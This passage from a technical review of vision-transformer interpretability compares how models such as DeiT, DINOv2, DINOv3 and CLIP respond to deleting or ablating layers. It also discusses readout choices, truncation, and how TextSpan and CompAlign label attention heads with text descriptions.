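A narrower version of the explanation is still possible. The four models with gradual curves were trained only on ImageNet, while DINOv2's training set, LVD-142M, also includes landmarks, street scenes, aircraft and thousands of ImageNet-22k categories outside ImageNet's 1,000. A network trained on one fairly small dataset may be able to start separating its classes early, whereas one trained on more varied images may keep its intermediate states more general and specialise late. However, CLIP and DINOv2 also learned from far more images than the other four, so comparing these six models cannot distinguish the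 effect of training only on ImageNet from the effect of training on a small dataset.

Existing models could be used to test whether exposure to the test classes during training makes accuracy decline gradually as layers are ablated. Oquab and colleagues trained the same 1.1-billion-parameter architecture for the same number of steps on four collections, then fitted linear probes. ImageNet-1K accuracy was 85.9% after training on ImageNet-22k, 85.3% on ImageNet-22k without the 1,000 test classes, 83.3% on 142 million unselected web images and 85.8% on LVD-142M. Ablating these four models from the last layer backwards would vary the training images and little else. If exposure to the test classes makes the decline gradual, accuracy should fall faster in the model trained on ImageNet-22k without them than in the model trained on all of ImageNet-22k.

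*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* provides models for another test. It trained the Web-DINO models on less curated web images and also trained a version on ImageNet-1K. The web-trained models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, reach 84.7% to 86.0% on ImageNet with a linear probe, so they would be accurate enough for an ablation study, which still has to be done.

### The readout

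DeiT, Swin and MaxViT have ImageNet classifiers, DINO and DINOv2 need a trained probe, and CLIP can use either its text vectors or a probe. Balasubramanian and colleagues don't specify in the paper or its appendix which readout they used for each model, and this choice could explain part of the difference between the curves.

This is easiest to see with probes that read more than one layer. Oquab and colleagues evaluated DINOv2 by training many linear classifiers at once, some on the output of the last block and some on the outputs of the last four blocks. Some classifiers also received the average of the patch tokens. They then reported the best result. If a probe reads the class token after each of the last four blocks of a 12-block model, with a weight matrix for each, its class scores are

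$$s = W_1 z_{9,0} + W_2 z_{10,0} + W_3 z_{11,0} + W_4 z_{12,0}$$

Block 12's update appears only in the last of the four states, but block 9's appears in all four, because each state contains everything added before it. Removing block 12's direct contribution therefore leaves three of the four inputs unchanged, whereas it changes the entire input of a probe that reads only $z_{12,0}$. The same network could produce a gentle curve with the four-block probe and a steep one with the one-block probe. If Balasubramanian and colleagues used a four-block probe for DINO and a one-block probe for DINOv2, that alone might explain some of the difference between the two models. The paper neither suggests this nor rules it out.

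CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which uses text vectors, leaves some class information unused. It may therefore start with smaller margins between classes, and ablation changes a prediction more easily when the margin is small. If ablation affects CLIP with text vectors and DeiT with its own classifier differently, the cause could be the margins, where the layers write their content, or both.

Claims about when class information appears are uncertain for the same reason. CLIP might show the same steady rise in accuracy as SigLIP 2 when a new probe is fitted at each layer, yet still collapse after a few ablations when the readout is fixed. The information would then be present in early layers but align with the text vectors only in later ones.

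### Distillation and skipped layers

DINO and DINOv2 are the most similar pair among the six models, since both are ViT-Bs that learned by self-distillation. But they differ in their data, the masked-patch objective, the KoLeo loss, the patch size and a final high-resolution training phase. The DINOv2 ViT-B was also distilled from another model.

Oquab and colleagues also used stochastic depth when they trained DINOv2 models from scratch, skipping a sublayer for a random 40% of the images, but they set this rate to zero for the distilled models, including the ViT-B. A network trained with stochastic depth has to give usable output when some of its updates are missing, which should encourage it to spread content over several layers. If the four ImageNet models were trained with stochastic depth and CLIP without it, stochastic depth would explain the six curves just as well as ImageNet does.

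Viespoli and Nanni provide some evidence that the training recipe matters even when the architecture and type of supervision are the same. They deleted layers from the running models, so they measured total effects. DeiT-Base tolerated roughly twice as many deletions as the original ViT-Base before it collapsed. The original was first trained on the larger ImageNet-21K, while DeiT was trained only on ImageNet-1K, with stronger augmentation and regularisation. Training on a smaller dataset may have made DeiT spread its content more widely over layers, but regularisation could explain the result equally well.

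### DINOv3 and masked autoencoders

No published study appears to have repeated the six-model ablation of direct effects with DINOv3. Viespoli and Nanni come closest. They left DINOv3 out of their ImageNet test because the released model has no classifier, but included it in a second experiment on 12 other datasets, ranging from CIFAR-10 to plankton, tree bark and tissue samples. For each dataset, they trained a new linear classifier for every shortened model.

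DINOv3 ViT-Large was the most fragile of the four models in this experiment. Its median accuracy, as a share of the intact model's accuracy on the same dataset, was below 100% at every number of deletions they tried. It stayed above 90% for up to 20 deletions, out of 48 sublayers, only when they ranked attention sublayers and MLPs together and deleted the least important first. The largest DINOv2 kept 98.0% after losing 40 of its 80 sublayers, and it also tolerates the loss of whole blocks well.

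Viespoli and Nanni suspect that distillation is the cause, since compressing such a large teacher into a much smaller network may leave no redundant layers. They call this a hypothesis because it rests on one distilled model. The DINOv2 they tested is also much deeper than the distilled model, and Oquab and colleagues trained it from scratch with stochastic depth. A better test would compare Oquab and colleagues' two DINOv2 ViT-Ls, one distilled (86.3% on ImageNet) and one trained from scratch (84.5%), though these also differ in stochastic depth and MLP design.

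Parodi and colleagues found another sign that DINOv3 divides its work among its layers differently. They measured the effective rank of the patch representations, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the patches vary. Among the base models, it was 20.1 in DINOv2, 13.9 in DINOv2 with registers and 6.6 in DINOv3. The rank falls from layer to layer in the small models too, and in DINOv3 it is already low by layer 6. However, these measurements cover only the patches, so they provide little evidence about which layers write the class information to the class token.

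A masked autoencoder (MAE), another kind of self-supervised model, learns to reconstruct images that have most of their patches hidden. *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compares an MAE with a supervised DeiT and with MoCo-v3, which learns by contrasting images. All three were ViT-Tiny models with 12 blocks and 5.7 million parameters, trained on ImageNet-1K.

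Wang and colleagues compared layers using centered kernel alignment, a measure of similarity between two sets of representations that ignores rotation and overall scale. MoCo-v3 resembled DeiT at nearly every depth. The MAE resembled DeiT only in the lower layers, and they infer that its higher layers extract less abstract content. All three models were trained on the same ImageNet images, and MoCo-v3 and the MAE were both trained without labels, so neither the training images nor the absence of labels alone determines how a model spreads its content over layers.

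Wang and colleagues then kept only the first few pretrained blocks, gave the remaining blocks random weights and trained the whole network on ImageNet for 100 epochs. For both self-supervised models, the first blocks provided most of the benefit of pretraining. The higher blocks mattered more on small datasets, which may help explain why the MAE did worst there after fine-tuning. On a set of flower photographs, for example, it scored 85.8%, against 94.8% for MoCo-v3 and 96.4% for DeiT.

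The procedure resembles ablation from the last layer, except that the network keeps training afterwards. It therefore measures how useful the pretrained weights are as a starting point. A block that the frozen model relies on completely could have no value by this measure if training quickly replaces it.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Comparing these models requires choosing a readout first, because the choice affects some models much more than others. Oquab and colleagues report that a large masked autoencoder (MAE) scores 49.4% on ImageNet with a nearest-neighbour vote and 76.6% with a linear probe, while a small DINO scores 78.6% and 79.2%. An ablation comparison based on nearest-neighbour scores would therefore start from a readout that misses much more of the linearly readable class information in the MAE than in DINO. The simplest remedy is to fit the same kind of probe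 to every model, including DeiT and CLIP, using the same training images and the same kind of output. For models without a class token, the probe needs an average over patch tokens, so updates at the patches count as direct effects. Running each ablation with both the original probe and a newly fitted one would also help.

The test images should be equally familiar to every model. ImageNet is familiar to DeiT, Swin, MaxViT and DINO, and largely familiar to DINOv2. iNaturalist (plants and animals) and Places205 (scenes) are reasonable additional tests because Oquab and colleagues did not use them to select DINOv2's training images. If DeiT still declines gradually on these datasets, its curve does not depend on familiar classes.

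Comparisons of how well models tolerate losing a few layers need to account for depth. Four sublayers are a sixth of ViT-B, which has 12 blocks, but only a twelfth of SwinV2-Base, which has 24 blocks. MaxViT's tolerance for losing its last four layers is less impressive given its greater depth. Plotting accuracy against the share of sublayers removed would correct for depth, but not for differences between MLP and attention sublayers. In CLIP, removing an MLP's direct contribution has almost no effect, so a curve that counts both types alike will be flat at some steps and steep at others.

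A comparison between models also has to delete their layers in the same order. Viespoli and Nanni delete the layers that change their input least, wherever these are in the network. This suits their goal of finding a smaller model that still works, but the order can differ between models, and the results don't show at what depth the class information enters.

Finally, models start from different accuracies. DINOv2's ViT-B reaches 84.5% on ImageNet with a linear probe, while CLIP's ViT-B/16 reaches about 70% zero-shot. Dividing by the intact score, as Viespoli and Nanni do, corrects for this but ignores chance. A better measure is

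$$R = \frac{a_{\text{ablated}} - a_{\text{chance}}}{a_{\text{intact}} - a_{\text{chance}}}$$

where $a$ is accuracy. On ImageNet, with chance at 0.1%, the correction is negligible. On a balanced test with three classes, a fall from 80% to 40% leaves half the accuracy but only a seventh of the part above chance.

On one of Viespoli and Nanni's own datasets, a set of breast-tissue images with three classes, the classifier for the intact DINOv2 failed to learn in its five epochs and gave the same answer for every image. Its accuracy was 41.67%, the share of images in the most common class. A shortened model that did the same would count as having kept 100% of the intact model's accuracy, even though neither classifier had learned to tell the classes apart.

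## What happens when whole layers are deleted from a running model?

When a sublayer is deleted from a running transformer, the residual stream carries the token vectors past it unchanged. Deleting a block removes both its attention sublayer and its MLP. Every later layer then receives an input without the deleted update, so the loss of accuracy is a total effect, which includes any changes in what those later layers compute. Like any zero-ablation, deletion also removes any constant that the layer added.

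### Choosing layers by how little they change

A ViT-B has 12 blocks, and there are 495 ways to delete four of them. To avoid trying them all, Viespoli and Nanni adapted LLM-Drop, a method for shortening language models, which scores each layer by how much it turns the token vectors:

$$S = 1 - \cos(\text{input}, \text{output})$$

The method computes the cosine for every token, then averages over all tokens and 512 unlabelled images. A layer with a score near 0 is almost an identity map. One pass through the intact model scores every layer, and the method deletes the $n$ layers with the lowest scores. It can rank whole blocks, attention sublayers or MLPs separately, or rank attention sublayers and MLPs together.

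A layer that makes a small change can still be important. Suppose a DINOv2 model has 256 patches and one class token, and a late layer rotates the class token by 90 degrees but leaves the patches unchanged. The layer's score is 1/257, or about 0.004. The lowest score of any block in the largest DINOv2 is 0.016, so this layer would be deleted first, even though a classifier that reads the class token may depend on it completely.

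Extreme values in the residual stream cause a similar problem. Suppose a token's state is (1000, 1), and the sign of the second number decides between "cat" and "dog". An update of (0, −2) changes the state to (1000, −1) and reverses the answer, but its score is only 0.000002. The score measures how far the state turns but not in which direction, and only the later layers and the readout determine which directions matter.

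The scores also describe each layer in the intact model, and the ranking doesn't change after the first deletion, even though two layers may each be dispensable only while the other is present.

There is a further reason for caution with the DINOv3 scores. If $S_A$, $S_M$ and $S_B$ are the scores of a block's attention sublayer, its MLP and the block as a whole, geometry requires

$$S_B \le 2(S_A + S_M)$$

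because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is twice their score. For DINOv3's last block, Viespoli and Nanni report sublayer scores of 0.003 and 0.001, so the block's score could be at most 0.008. They report 0.865. The inequality fails in each of the model's last eight blocks, which means that the block scores and sublayer scores can't describe the same vectors. The accuracies after deletion are still valid measurements, but the sublayers with the lowest scores may not be those that change the state least.

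### Deleting layers at random

The classic experiment is in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021). Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues deleted single blocks, attention sublayers or MLPs from supervised vision transformers of several sizes. Deleting any one of these, apart from the first block, did not substantially lower ImageNet accuracy.

They then deleted several blocks, attention sublayers or MLPs at a time, making 25 random selections for each number of deletions and always keeping the first block. Larger models tolerated more deletions. Deleting attention sublayers hurt performance more than deleting the same number of MLPs, and deleting whole blocks hurt it more than either. The comparison is fair because random selection meant that the three kinds of deletion affected similar depths on average.

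The models were pretrained on about 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images, then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Those pretrained on more images were less robust to layer deletion. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggest that these models may make fuller use of their layers.

They also show that averaging over all tokens can hide what late layers do. Across the later blocks of a ViT-L/16, the representation of all tokens together hardly changes, which makes those blocks look redundant. The class token, however, changes slowly in the early blocks and rapidly in the late ones. In a ViT-B/16, they blocked attention between patches but let the class token and the patches keep attending to each other. This had little effect in the last blocks but caused a significant loss in the first. Late attention therefore matters mainly for the information it brings to the class token.

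### Deleting blocks and keeping the original classifier

Viespoli and Nanni tested five models, four of which came with an ImageNet classifier. DINOv2-Giant, with 1.1 billion parameters and 40 blocks, is by far the deepest. The table shows ImageNet accuracy in per cent after they deleted the lowest-scoring blocks without retraining.

| Blocks deleted | ViT-Base (12 blocks) | DeiT-Base (12 blocks) | DINOv2-Giant (40 blocks) |
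|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.3 | 81.8 | 86.5 |
| 1 | 73.2 | 81.4 | – |
| 2 | 59.6 | 79.2 | 86.5 |
| 3 | 36.9 | 77.5 | – |
| 4 | 3.3 | 72.2 | 86.5 |
| 6 | – | 38.5 | – |
| 8 | – | – | 85.7 |
| 12 | – | – | 81.1 |
| 16 | – | – | 65.1 |

Greater depth only partly explains why DINOv2-Giant tolerates layer deletion better than the smaller models. It still scores 81.1% after losing twelve blocks, or 30% of its depth. When the smaller models lose four blocks, a third of their depth, DeiT drops almost 10 points and ViT-Base loses nearly all its accuracy.

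ViT-Base and DeiT-Base have the same architecture, so the gap between them must come from their training or from the blocks selected using the score. The four deleted blocks, numbered from 0 as in Viespoli and Nanni, were 6 to 9 in ViT-Base and 2, 3, 9 and 11 in DeiT-Base. The result also depends on the images used to compute the scores. With 500 ImageNet photographs instead of the original 512 small pictures, ViT-Base reaches 66.6% after two deletions, rather than 59.6%.

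Another of their experiments helps separate the two explanations. They reran TOAST, a method that replaces consecutive blocks with one fitted linear map, using the blocks whose replacement gave the best accuracy on 2,000 other images. With four blocks replaced, DeiT-Base scored 58.8% and ViT-Base 21.8%, so DeiT is sturdier even when the blocks are chosen well for each model. DeiT had less pretraining data, so this agrees with Bhojanapalli and colleagues' finding, but its training recipe also differed in other ways. DINOv2-Giant was trained on 142 million images and is the sturdiest of all, so a large training set does not by itself make a model fragile.

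#### Ten blocks, ten attention sublayers or ten MLPs

DINOv2-Giant keeps 98.4% of its accuracy after losing ten whole blocks, but only 83.7% after losing ten attention sublayers and 89.5% after losing ten MLPs. Deleting more seems to do less harm, which Viespoli and Nanni call counterintuitive. The earlier result with random deletions was the reverse.

The published scores suggest that this difference comes from the position of the deleted layers. The ten lowest-scoring blocks are blocks 2 to 10 and block 38, so nine of them are in the first third of the network. The ten lowest-scoring attention sublayers are those in the last ten blocks, as are the ten lowest-scoring MLPs. The comparison is therefore mostly between early blocks and late sublayers, and it can't show that deleting a whole block does less damage than deleting half of one.

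A random control in the same paper gave a similar result. Viespoli and Nanni deleted randomly chosen parts, trained a new classifier on five datasets and averaged over three draws. DINOv2-Giant's score fell 1.4 points without eight random blocks and 2.0 points without eight random MLPs, a difference too small to mean much with so few draws. ViT-Base's score fell 13.3 points without four random blocks and 9.2 points without four random MLPs, so removing whole blocks did more harm in that model, as in the 2021 study.

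Choosing blocks by score worked better than choosing them at random in 37 of 46 comparisons, by 5.3 points on average. Most of this advantage came from ViT-Base and SwinV2-Base. In DINOv2-Giant, where every block has a low score, the difference was not statistically significant.

### Training a new classifier

The next table shows mean accuracies (%) from Viespoli and Nanni's second experiment, in which each shortened model had a new linear classifier for each of 12 other datasets.

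| Deleted | DINOv2-Giant | DINOv3 ViT-Large | SwinV2-Base | ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 82.0 | 84.9 | 80.0 | 79.3 |
| 4 blocks | 82.1 | 77.2 | 81.4 | 77.3 |
| 8 blocks | 82.0 | 57.1 | 82.1 | 65.6 |
| 8 attention sublayers | 83.7 | 41.4 | 80.7 | 60.4 |
| 8 MLPs | 87.5 | 55.8 | 84.3 | 76.1 |

ViT-Base recovers the most accuracy when new classifiers are trained. With four blocks removed, its original classifier scored 3.3% on ImageNet, while new classifiers average 77.3% on the other datasets, only two points below the intact model. The tasks differ, and most are easier than ImageNet's 1,000-class problem, but the shortened model clearly retains much of its visual information.

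Some models perform better with layers deleted. Deleting the last eight MLPs from DINOv2-Giant improves its results by 5.5 points on average. Two small datasets account for most of this gain, including the set of breast-tissue images on which the intact model's classifier failed to learn. The typical gain is about 1.2 points, and the improvement remains significant without the breast-tissue set. The classifiers trained for only five epochs, which may explain part of the improvement if the shortened model's vectors are easier to fit quickly.

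For DINOv2-Giant, Viespoli and Nanni also tested whether the difference from the intact model was reliably smaller than two points. It was when four or eight blocks were deleted. With 12 deleted, the test was inconclusive, although an ordinary significance test found no difference there either.

When every attention sublayer is deleted, no information can pass from the patches to the class token, so a classifier that reads only the class token must give the same answer for every image. ViT-Base scores 15.1% without its 12 attention sublayers, about what a constant answer would score. DINOv2-Giant scores 55.0% without its 40 attention sublayers, so its classifier evidently reads the patch tokens as well. Those tokens give it information that doesn't depend on late attention, which may explain some of DINOv2's robustness compared with ViT-Base.

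#### DINOv3

With 4, 8 or 12 layers deleted, DINOv3 ViT-Large did significantly worse than the intact model in every configuration tested for significance. Viespoli and Nanni suggest, but did not test, that distillation from a very large teacher leaves few redundant layers.

Their own numbers complicate it. In DINOv3, the eight lowest-scoring attention sublayers are those of the last eight blocks, and so are the eight lowest-scoring MLPs. When the joint ranking reaches 16 deletions, the scores and the reported amount of computation imply that it has removed exactly those eight blocks and nothing else. This allows a comparison at the same depth:

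| Deleted from DINOv3's last eight blocks | Mean accuracy with a new classifier |
|---|---|
| nothing | 84.9% |
| attention sublayers | 41.4% |
| MLPs | 55.8% |
| both | 72.2% |

Deleting both sublayers leaves accuracy 16 to 31 points higher than deleting only one, which could not happen if the losses came only from missing information. Much of the damage in the middle rows must come from the remaining sublayers, which process inputs unlike any they received in training and corrupt a state that was still usable. Accuracy also depends on which blocks are deleted. Deleting eight blocks by their block scores removes blocks 1 to 3 and 7 to 11 and leaves accuracy at 57.1%.

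Deleting all eight of DINOv3's late blocks lowers its score by nearly 13 points, so the model still depends on them. But the results from deleting only one type of sublayer overstate how much irreplaceable content each type holds.

### Why does DINOv2 collapse in one study and not in another?

Balasubramanian and colleagues found that DINOv2's accuracy drops quickly to zero when they replace the direct contributions of its last layers with their means. Viespoli and Nanni deleted a quarter of DINOv2's blocks with almost no loss in performance. The studies used models with 12 and 40 blocks respectively, removed different layers, and measured different effects.

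Only the choice of layers has been varied within one model. Viespoli and Nanni used TOAST to replace 16 consecutive blocks of DINOv2-Giant with a linear map. The model scored 74.4% on ImageNet, a loss of 12 points, when they chose the blocks by the model's accuracy on other images, but only 13.6% when they chose the blocks that a linear map could imitate most closely. The choice of layers is therefore a plausible explanation for the two studies' different results, since one removed the end of the network and the other mostly removed blocks near the start, leaving in place the late blocks that write the class information.

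Neither study varied model size within DINOv2 or compared direct and total effects on the same layers. However, for a classifier that reads the class token, the two effects are the same, apart from the final normalisation, when the whole end of a network is removed. Replacing every update after a certain block with its mean leaves the class token at its state after that block plus a constant. This is true whether the replacement happens during the run or afterwards, because there are no later layers to be affected. The two effects differ when other layers follow the deleted ones, as they do for blocks 2 to 10.

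The readout is a fourth difference and may be the most important. When the joint ranking deletes 40 of DINOv2-Giant's 80 sublayers, it removes everything after block 20 and the MLPs of blocks 19 and 20, according to the published scores. This leaves the first half of the network almost intact. This is the half-length model that kept 98.0% of the full model's accuracy with a new classifier. On a set of tree-bark photographs, it scores 89.8% and the full model scores 90.7%, with both classifiers trained for 20 epochs.

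So in the largest DINOv2, a linear classifier can extract most of the class information these tasks need from halfway through the network. Accuracy could still collapse under a fixed classifier, because that classifier is fitted to the form the last layers give this information. This has not been tested on the smaller DINOv2 or on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Cutting both models after every block and testing each shortened version with the old classifier and a newly trained one would settle the question.

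### Cutting off the last layers

Truncation means removing the end of a network and reading out an earlier layer. It was standard practice in self-supervised learning before anyone applied it to ablation. Researchers train many self-supervised models with a small extra network on top, called a projector, and discard it afterwards. DINO's head is discarded in this way, so even an "intact" DINO is a truncated model.

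Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *Guillotine Regularization*, studied why this helps. They describe a network with $L$ layers as a trunk followed by a head:

$$H_L = \underbrace{f^{(L)} \circ \cdots \circ f^{(t+1)}}_{\text{head}} \circ \underbrace{f^{(t)} \circ \cdots \circ f^{(1)}}_{\text{trunk}}(X)$$

The researcher trains the trunk and head together on the original task, then discards the head, freezes the trunk and trains a new readout on $H_t$. Most of the experiments used a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with a three-layer projector. For some self-supervised methods, a linear probe on the trunk scored up to 30 percentage points higher on ImageNet than one on the projector's output. In a network trained on ImageNet's labels, a probe for ImageNet classes worked best on the last layer.

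Bordes and colleagues attribute this to how well the training task matches the test. SimCLR, a self-supervised method, trains a model to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same picture, which encourages it to discard whatever the alterations change. When they instead trained the model to give similar vectors to pictures of the same class, the projector's output outperformed the trunk's on ImageNet. The best layer to cut after also depends on the test. With ordinary SimCLR, the trunk's output worked best for ImageNet, but the first projector layer's worked best for satellite images and for CLEVR, a set of artificial scenes with simple objects.

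A large model with CLIP-style training can also have useful features well before the encoder's last layer. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained such a model with 2 billion parameters on images, videos and captions. Its final output is excellent for zero-shot classification, but its frozen intermediate features rival those of the largest DINOv2 on spatial tasks. On language tasks, they rival those of AIMv2-3B, an encoder trained to generate captions. The best layer depends on the task.

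To make these features available at the output, Bolya and colleagues trained two further versions of the encoder. One adapts to a language model. The other, the spatial version, learns to reproduce the model's own frozen intermediate features at its last layer, with guidance from SAM 2, a segmentation model. The spatial version set a record at the time on the COCO benchmark, with a detection accuracy of 66.0 box mAP. This further training is not an ablation, because it changes the weights, but the comparison of frozen layers is close to an ablation.

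So a late layer can be necessary for one task and harmful for another. Deleting the last blocks of such an encoder would presumably ruin its ability to match images with captions, yet a detector trained on the output of the remaining layers might do better than one trained on the full encoder's output. In an ablation study that measures only classification, those blocks would appear essential, and the results would not show that they make spatial information harder to read.

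Bolya and colleagues credit their training recipe for the quality of the intermediate features, so those of older CLIP models may not be as good. Their claim that contrastive training with captions is sufficient on its own is slightly too strong, because their recipe also includes a loss that makes the tokens of masked patches match those of the same patches unmasked. This loss, which is similar to one used in DINOv2, may partly explain why the middle layers are so good at spatial tasks.

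## Do individual attention heads encode nameable properties?

Deleting one attention sublayer of a ViT-L removes 16 heads at once, and those heads may do quite different things. Because each head's contribution in CLIP can be compared with text, Gandelsman and colleagues were able to describe heads in words, using an algorithm called TextSpan. For some heads, nearly all the descriptions are of one kind, such as colours for one head and places for another.

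### How TextSpan labels a head

TextSpan finds the descriptions that account for most of the variation in a head's output. It resembles principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, except that every direction has to come from a text. The steps are:

1. Run a set of images through the model and record the head's contribution $c_k$ to the vector of each image $k$.
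2. Encode a large pool of descriptions with CLIP's text encoder, and project each text vector $r_j$ onto the space that the head's outputs span.
3. For each description, take the inner product of $r_j$ with every $c_k$. Choose the description $r_*$ whose inner products vary most across the images.
4. Remove the chosen direction from all the head outputs, and from all the text vectors in the same way:

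$$c_k \leftarrow c_k - \frac{\langle c_k, r_*\rangle}{\|r_*\|^2}\, r_*$$

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are $m$ descriptions.

Suppose a head's output has two dimensions, and on four images it is (3,1), (−3,1), (3,−1) and (−3,−1). The pool contains "red" with the vector (1,0), "crimson" with (0.8,0.6) and "striped" with (0,1). The variances of the inner products are 9 for "red", 6.12 for "crimson" and 1 for "striped", so "red" comes first. Removing the direction of "red" leaves (0,1) or (0,−1) for each image and (0,0.6) for "crimson", while "striped" stays at (0,1). The variances are now 0.36 for "crimson" and 1 for "striped", so "striped" comes second.

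If the pool had not contained "striped", the second label would have been "crimson", even though the remaining variation has nothing to do with redness. Later descriptions in a list can therefore be misleading. The algorithm chooses each one for the part of its meaning that earlier descriptions don't cover, which may be a part no reader would think of.

The pool of descriptions matters for the same reason. Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for general image descriptions, then for more examples of patterns they noticed in the first results, such as colours and letters. This produced 3,498 sentences. The pool has plenty of suitable descriptions for a head that tracks colour, but may have few for one that tracks background blur.

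### What the labels look like in CLIP

Gandelsman and colleagues labelled all 64 heads in the last four layers of a ViT-L/14. The table gives some of the top descriptions for seven of them, with layers and heads numbered from 0.

| Layer and head | Apparent property | Some of the top descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 22, 11 | colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Image with a red color" |
| 23, 10 | counting | "Image with six subjects", "The number fifteen" |
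| 21, 11 | location | "Picture taken in Alberta, Canada", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| 22, 1 | shape | "A semicircular arch", "An oval" |
| 22, 8 | letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter D" |
| 20, 12 | unclear | "Detailed illustration", "An image of the number 10" |
| 23, 9 | unclear | "ornate cathedral", "A clover" |

Even a coherent list of descriptions can leave a head's property uncertain. The descriptions of the counting head include both groups of people and written numbers, so the head might respond to quantity, numerals or both. The letter head is less ambiguous, and *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) notes that other researchers have also found letter-reading heads in CLIP's late layers.

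Gandelsman and colleagues checked the labels by retrieving the images for which a head's output was most similar to its top description. The images generally matched the text. They also searched for similar images using the output of one head instead of the whole image vector. For the same query picture, the search returned black-and-white objects when it used a colour head and pictures with two objects when it used a counting head. One can also trace a description back to image positions. When a location head's strongest description was a photo taken in Paris, the contributions came mainly from the patches showing the Eiffel Tower. These examples don't measure how often the labels are right, but they would be hard to obtain if the labels were arbitrary.

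The TextSpan paper gives three possible explanations for the heads without a clear role. Some heads may not encode any coherent property. The pool of descriptions may not include the property that a head encodes. Or several heads may work together, so that their outputs make sense only in combination. TextSpan can't distinguish these explanations, since all three produce the same jumbled list. A larger and more varied pool would test the second, and labelling the summed output of several heads would test the third.

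### How much the 60 directions prove

The ablation described earlier is the quantitative check. It kept only the 64 late heads and restricted each to its own 60 TextSpan directions, and accuracy fell from 75.25% for the intact model to 72.77%.

This result is weak evidence for the labels. Each head in this model computes value vectors of 64 numbers, so its contributions occupy only about 64 dimensions, even though they are written as vectors of 768 numbers. Sixty different directions cover nearly all of that space, whatever the texts mean.

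Comparisons between pools test the labels better, especially with few directions. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced their sentences with the 3,498 most common English words, and then with the same number of random vectors. The original sentences gave higher accuracy than either replacement at every size tested, from 10 to 60 directions per head. A pool of 28,767 sentences written for the ImageNet classes did better still with few directions, but its advantage had nearly disappeared at 60, as expected when the directions almost fill the space. So meaningful sentences capture more of what matters for classification than arbitrary directions do, but this doesn't show that a person can tell what a head does from its first five sentences.

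### How many heads have a coherent label?

Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, counted how many heads had coherent descriptions. For each head in the last four layers of six CLIP models, they took the top five TextSpan descriptions and had ChatGPT propose a label. Three language models judged whether each description fitted the label, and a description counted only if all three agreed that it did. The share of heads for which all five descriptions fitted ranged from 16.7% in OpenAI's ViT-B/32 (8 of 48 heads) to 32.8% in a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B (21 of 64). One of the researchers judged 100 descriptions by hand and agreed well with the language models.

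The share of heads with a definite role is probably lower than these figures, because a broad label fits almost anything. Of the 13 heads that got the top score in a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B, six have broad labels such as "Descriptions", "Themes" and "Aesthetics". The other seven have more specific labels, namely locations, objects, colours and artwork.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DeAR*, measured how varied a head's descriptions are. They grouped the descriptions for the late heads of a ViT-B/16 by meaning, which gave 12 clusters, and chose five for their analysis (colour, shape, texture, object and location). With $P(c)$ for the share of a head's descriptions that fall closest to concept $c$, its concept entropy is

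$$H = -\sum_c P(c)\,\log_2 P(c)$$

A head whose descriptions all concern colour has an entropy of 0, and one whose descriptions are split equally among five concepts has an entropy of about 2.3. Ma and colleagues call heads with low entropy attribute heads and those with high entropy generalization heads. But high entropy alone does not show that a head generalizes, since a jumbled list may come from a versatile head or from a poor set of descriptions.

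They used the roles to adapt CLIP to new classification tasks, shielding the generalization heads from the new tokens added during adaptation. Across 11 datasets, the adapted model reached 79.7% on classes left out of the adaptation training, compared with 74.2% for ordinary CLIP. This fits their account of the roles, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using them, because the method also adds the new tokens, two extra loss terms and a learned way of combining outputs.

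Both groups appear to have labelled the same OpenCLIP model. They agree on three heads in the last layer, which they associate with locations, objects and colours. Ma and colleagues call one head in the layer before "texture", while Madasu and colleagues call it "artwork". Its descriptions include both embroidery and artworks with grids, so either name is defensible. Ma and colleagues also present a head in the last layer as a clear case of shape, but it isn't among the 13 top-scoring heads of Madasu and colleagues. Its descriptions mix octagons and triangles with herringbone and polka dots. TextSpan seems to be repeatable, but naming a head from its list of descriptions takes a good deal of judgment.

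### Labelling heads without a text encoder

To describe the heads of DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT in words, Balasubramanian and colleagues translate their outputs into CLIP's space. After splitting a representation into contributions $c_i$ with RepDecompose, their method, CompAlign, fits a separate linear map $f_i$ for every component by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\; z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\right] + \lambda \sum_i \left\| f_i^\top f_i - I\right\|_F$$

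where $z_{\text{CLIP}}$ is CLIP's vector for the same image. The first term makes the translated contributions add up to something that points the same way as CLIP's vector. The second keeps each map close to orthogonal, meaning that it rotates or reflects vectors without stretching them.

If a head's output varies by 3 units with shape and 1 unit with texture, a map that stretched the texture direction tenfold would make this shape head look like a texture head. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore require that a longer vector never become the shorter one after translation, even when the two vectors go through different maps. They prove that only orthogonal maps satisfy this, up to one scale factor shared by all the maps. Vectors of equal length must stay equal in length, so each map multiplies all lengths by a constant, and applying two maps to the same vector shows that their constants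 must be equal. In practice, the loss encourages orthogonality but does not guarantee it.

#### The exact match rate

DeiT has its own ImageNet classifier, so it can be used to test the translation. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran TextSpan on DeiT's components, using the classifier's class vectors in place of texts, to find the ten ImageNet classes that best describe each component. They then translated the components into CLIP's space and chose ten classes again using CLIP's text vectors.

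| Way of translating DeiT's components | Share of the ten classes that match | Cosine distance from CLIP's vector |
|---|---|---|
| one map for all components | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| separate maps, no orthogonality term | 0.155 | 0.18 |
| CompAlign | 0.185 | 0.17 |

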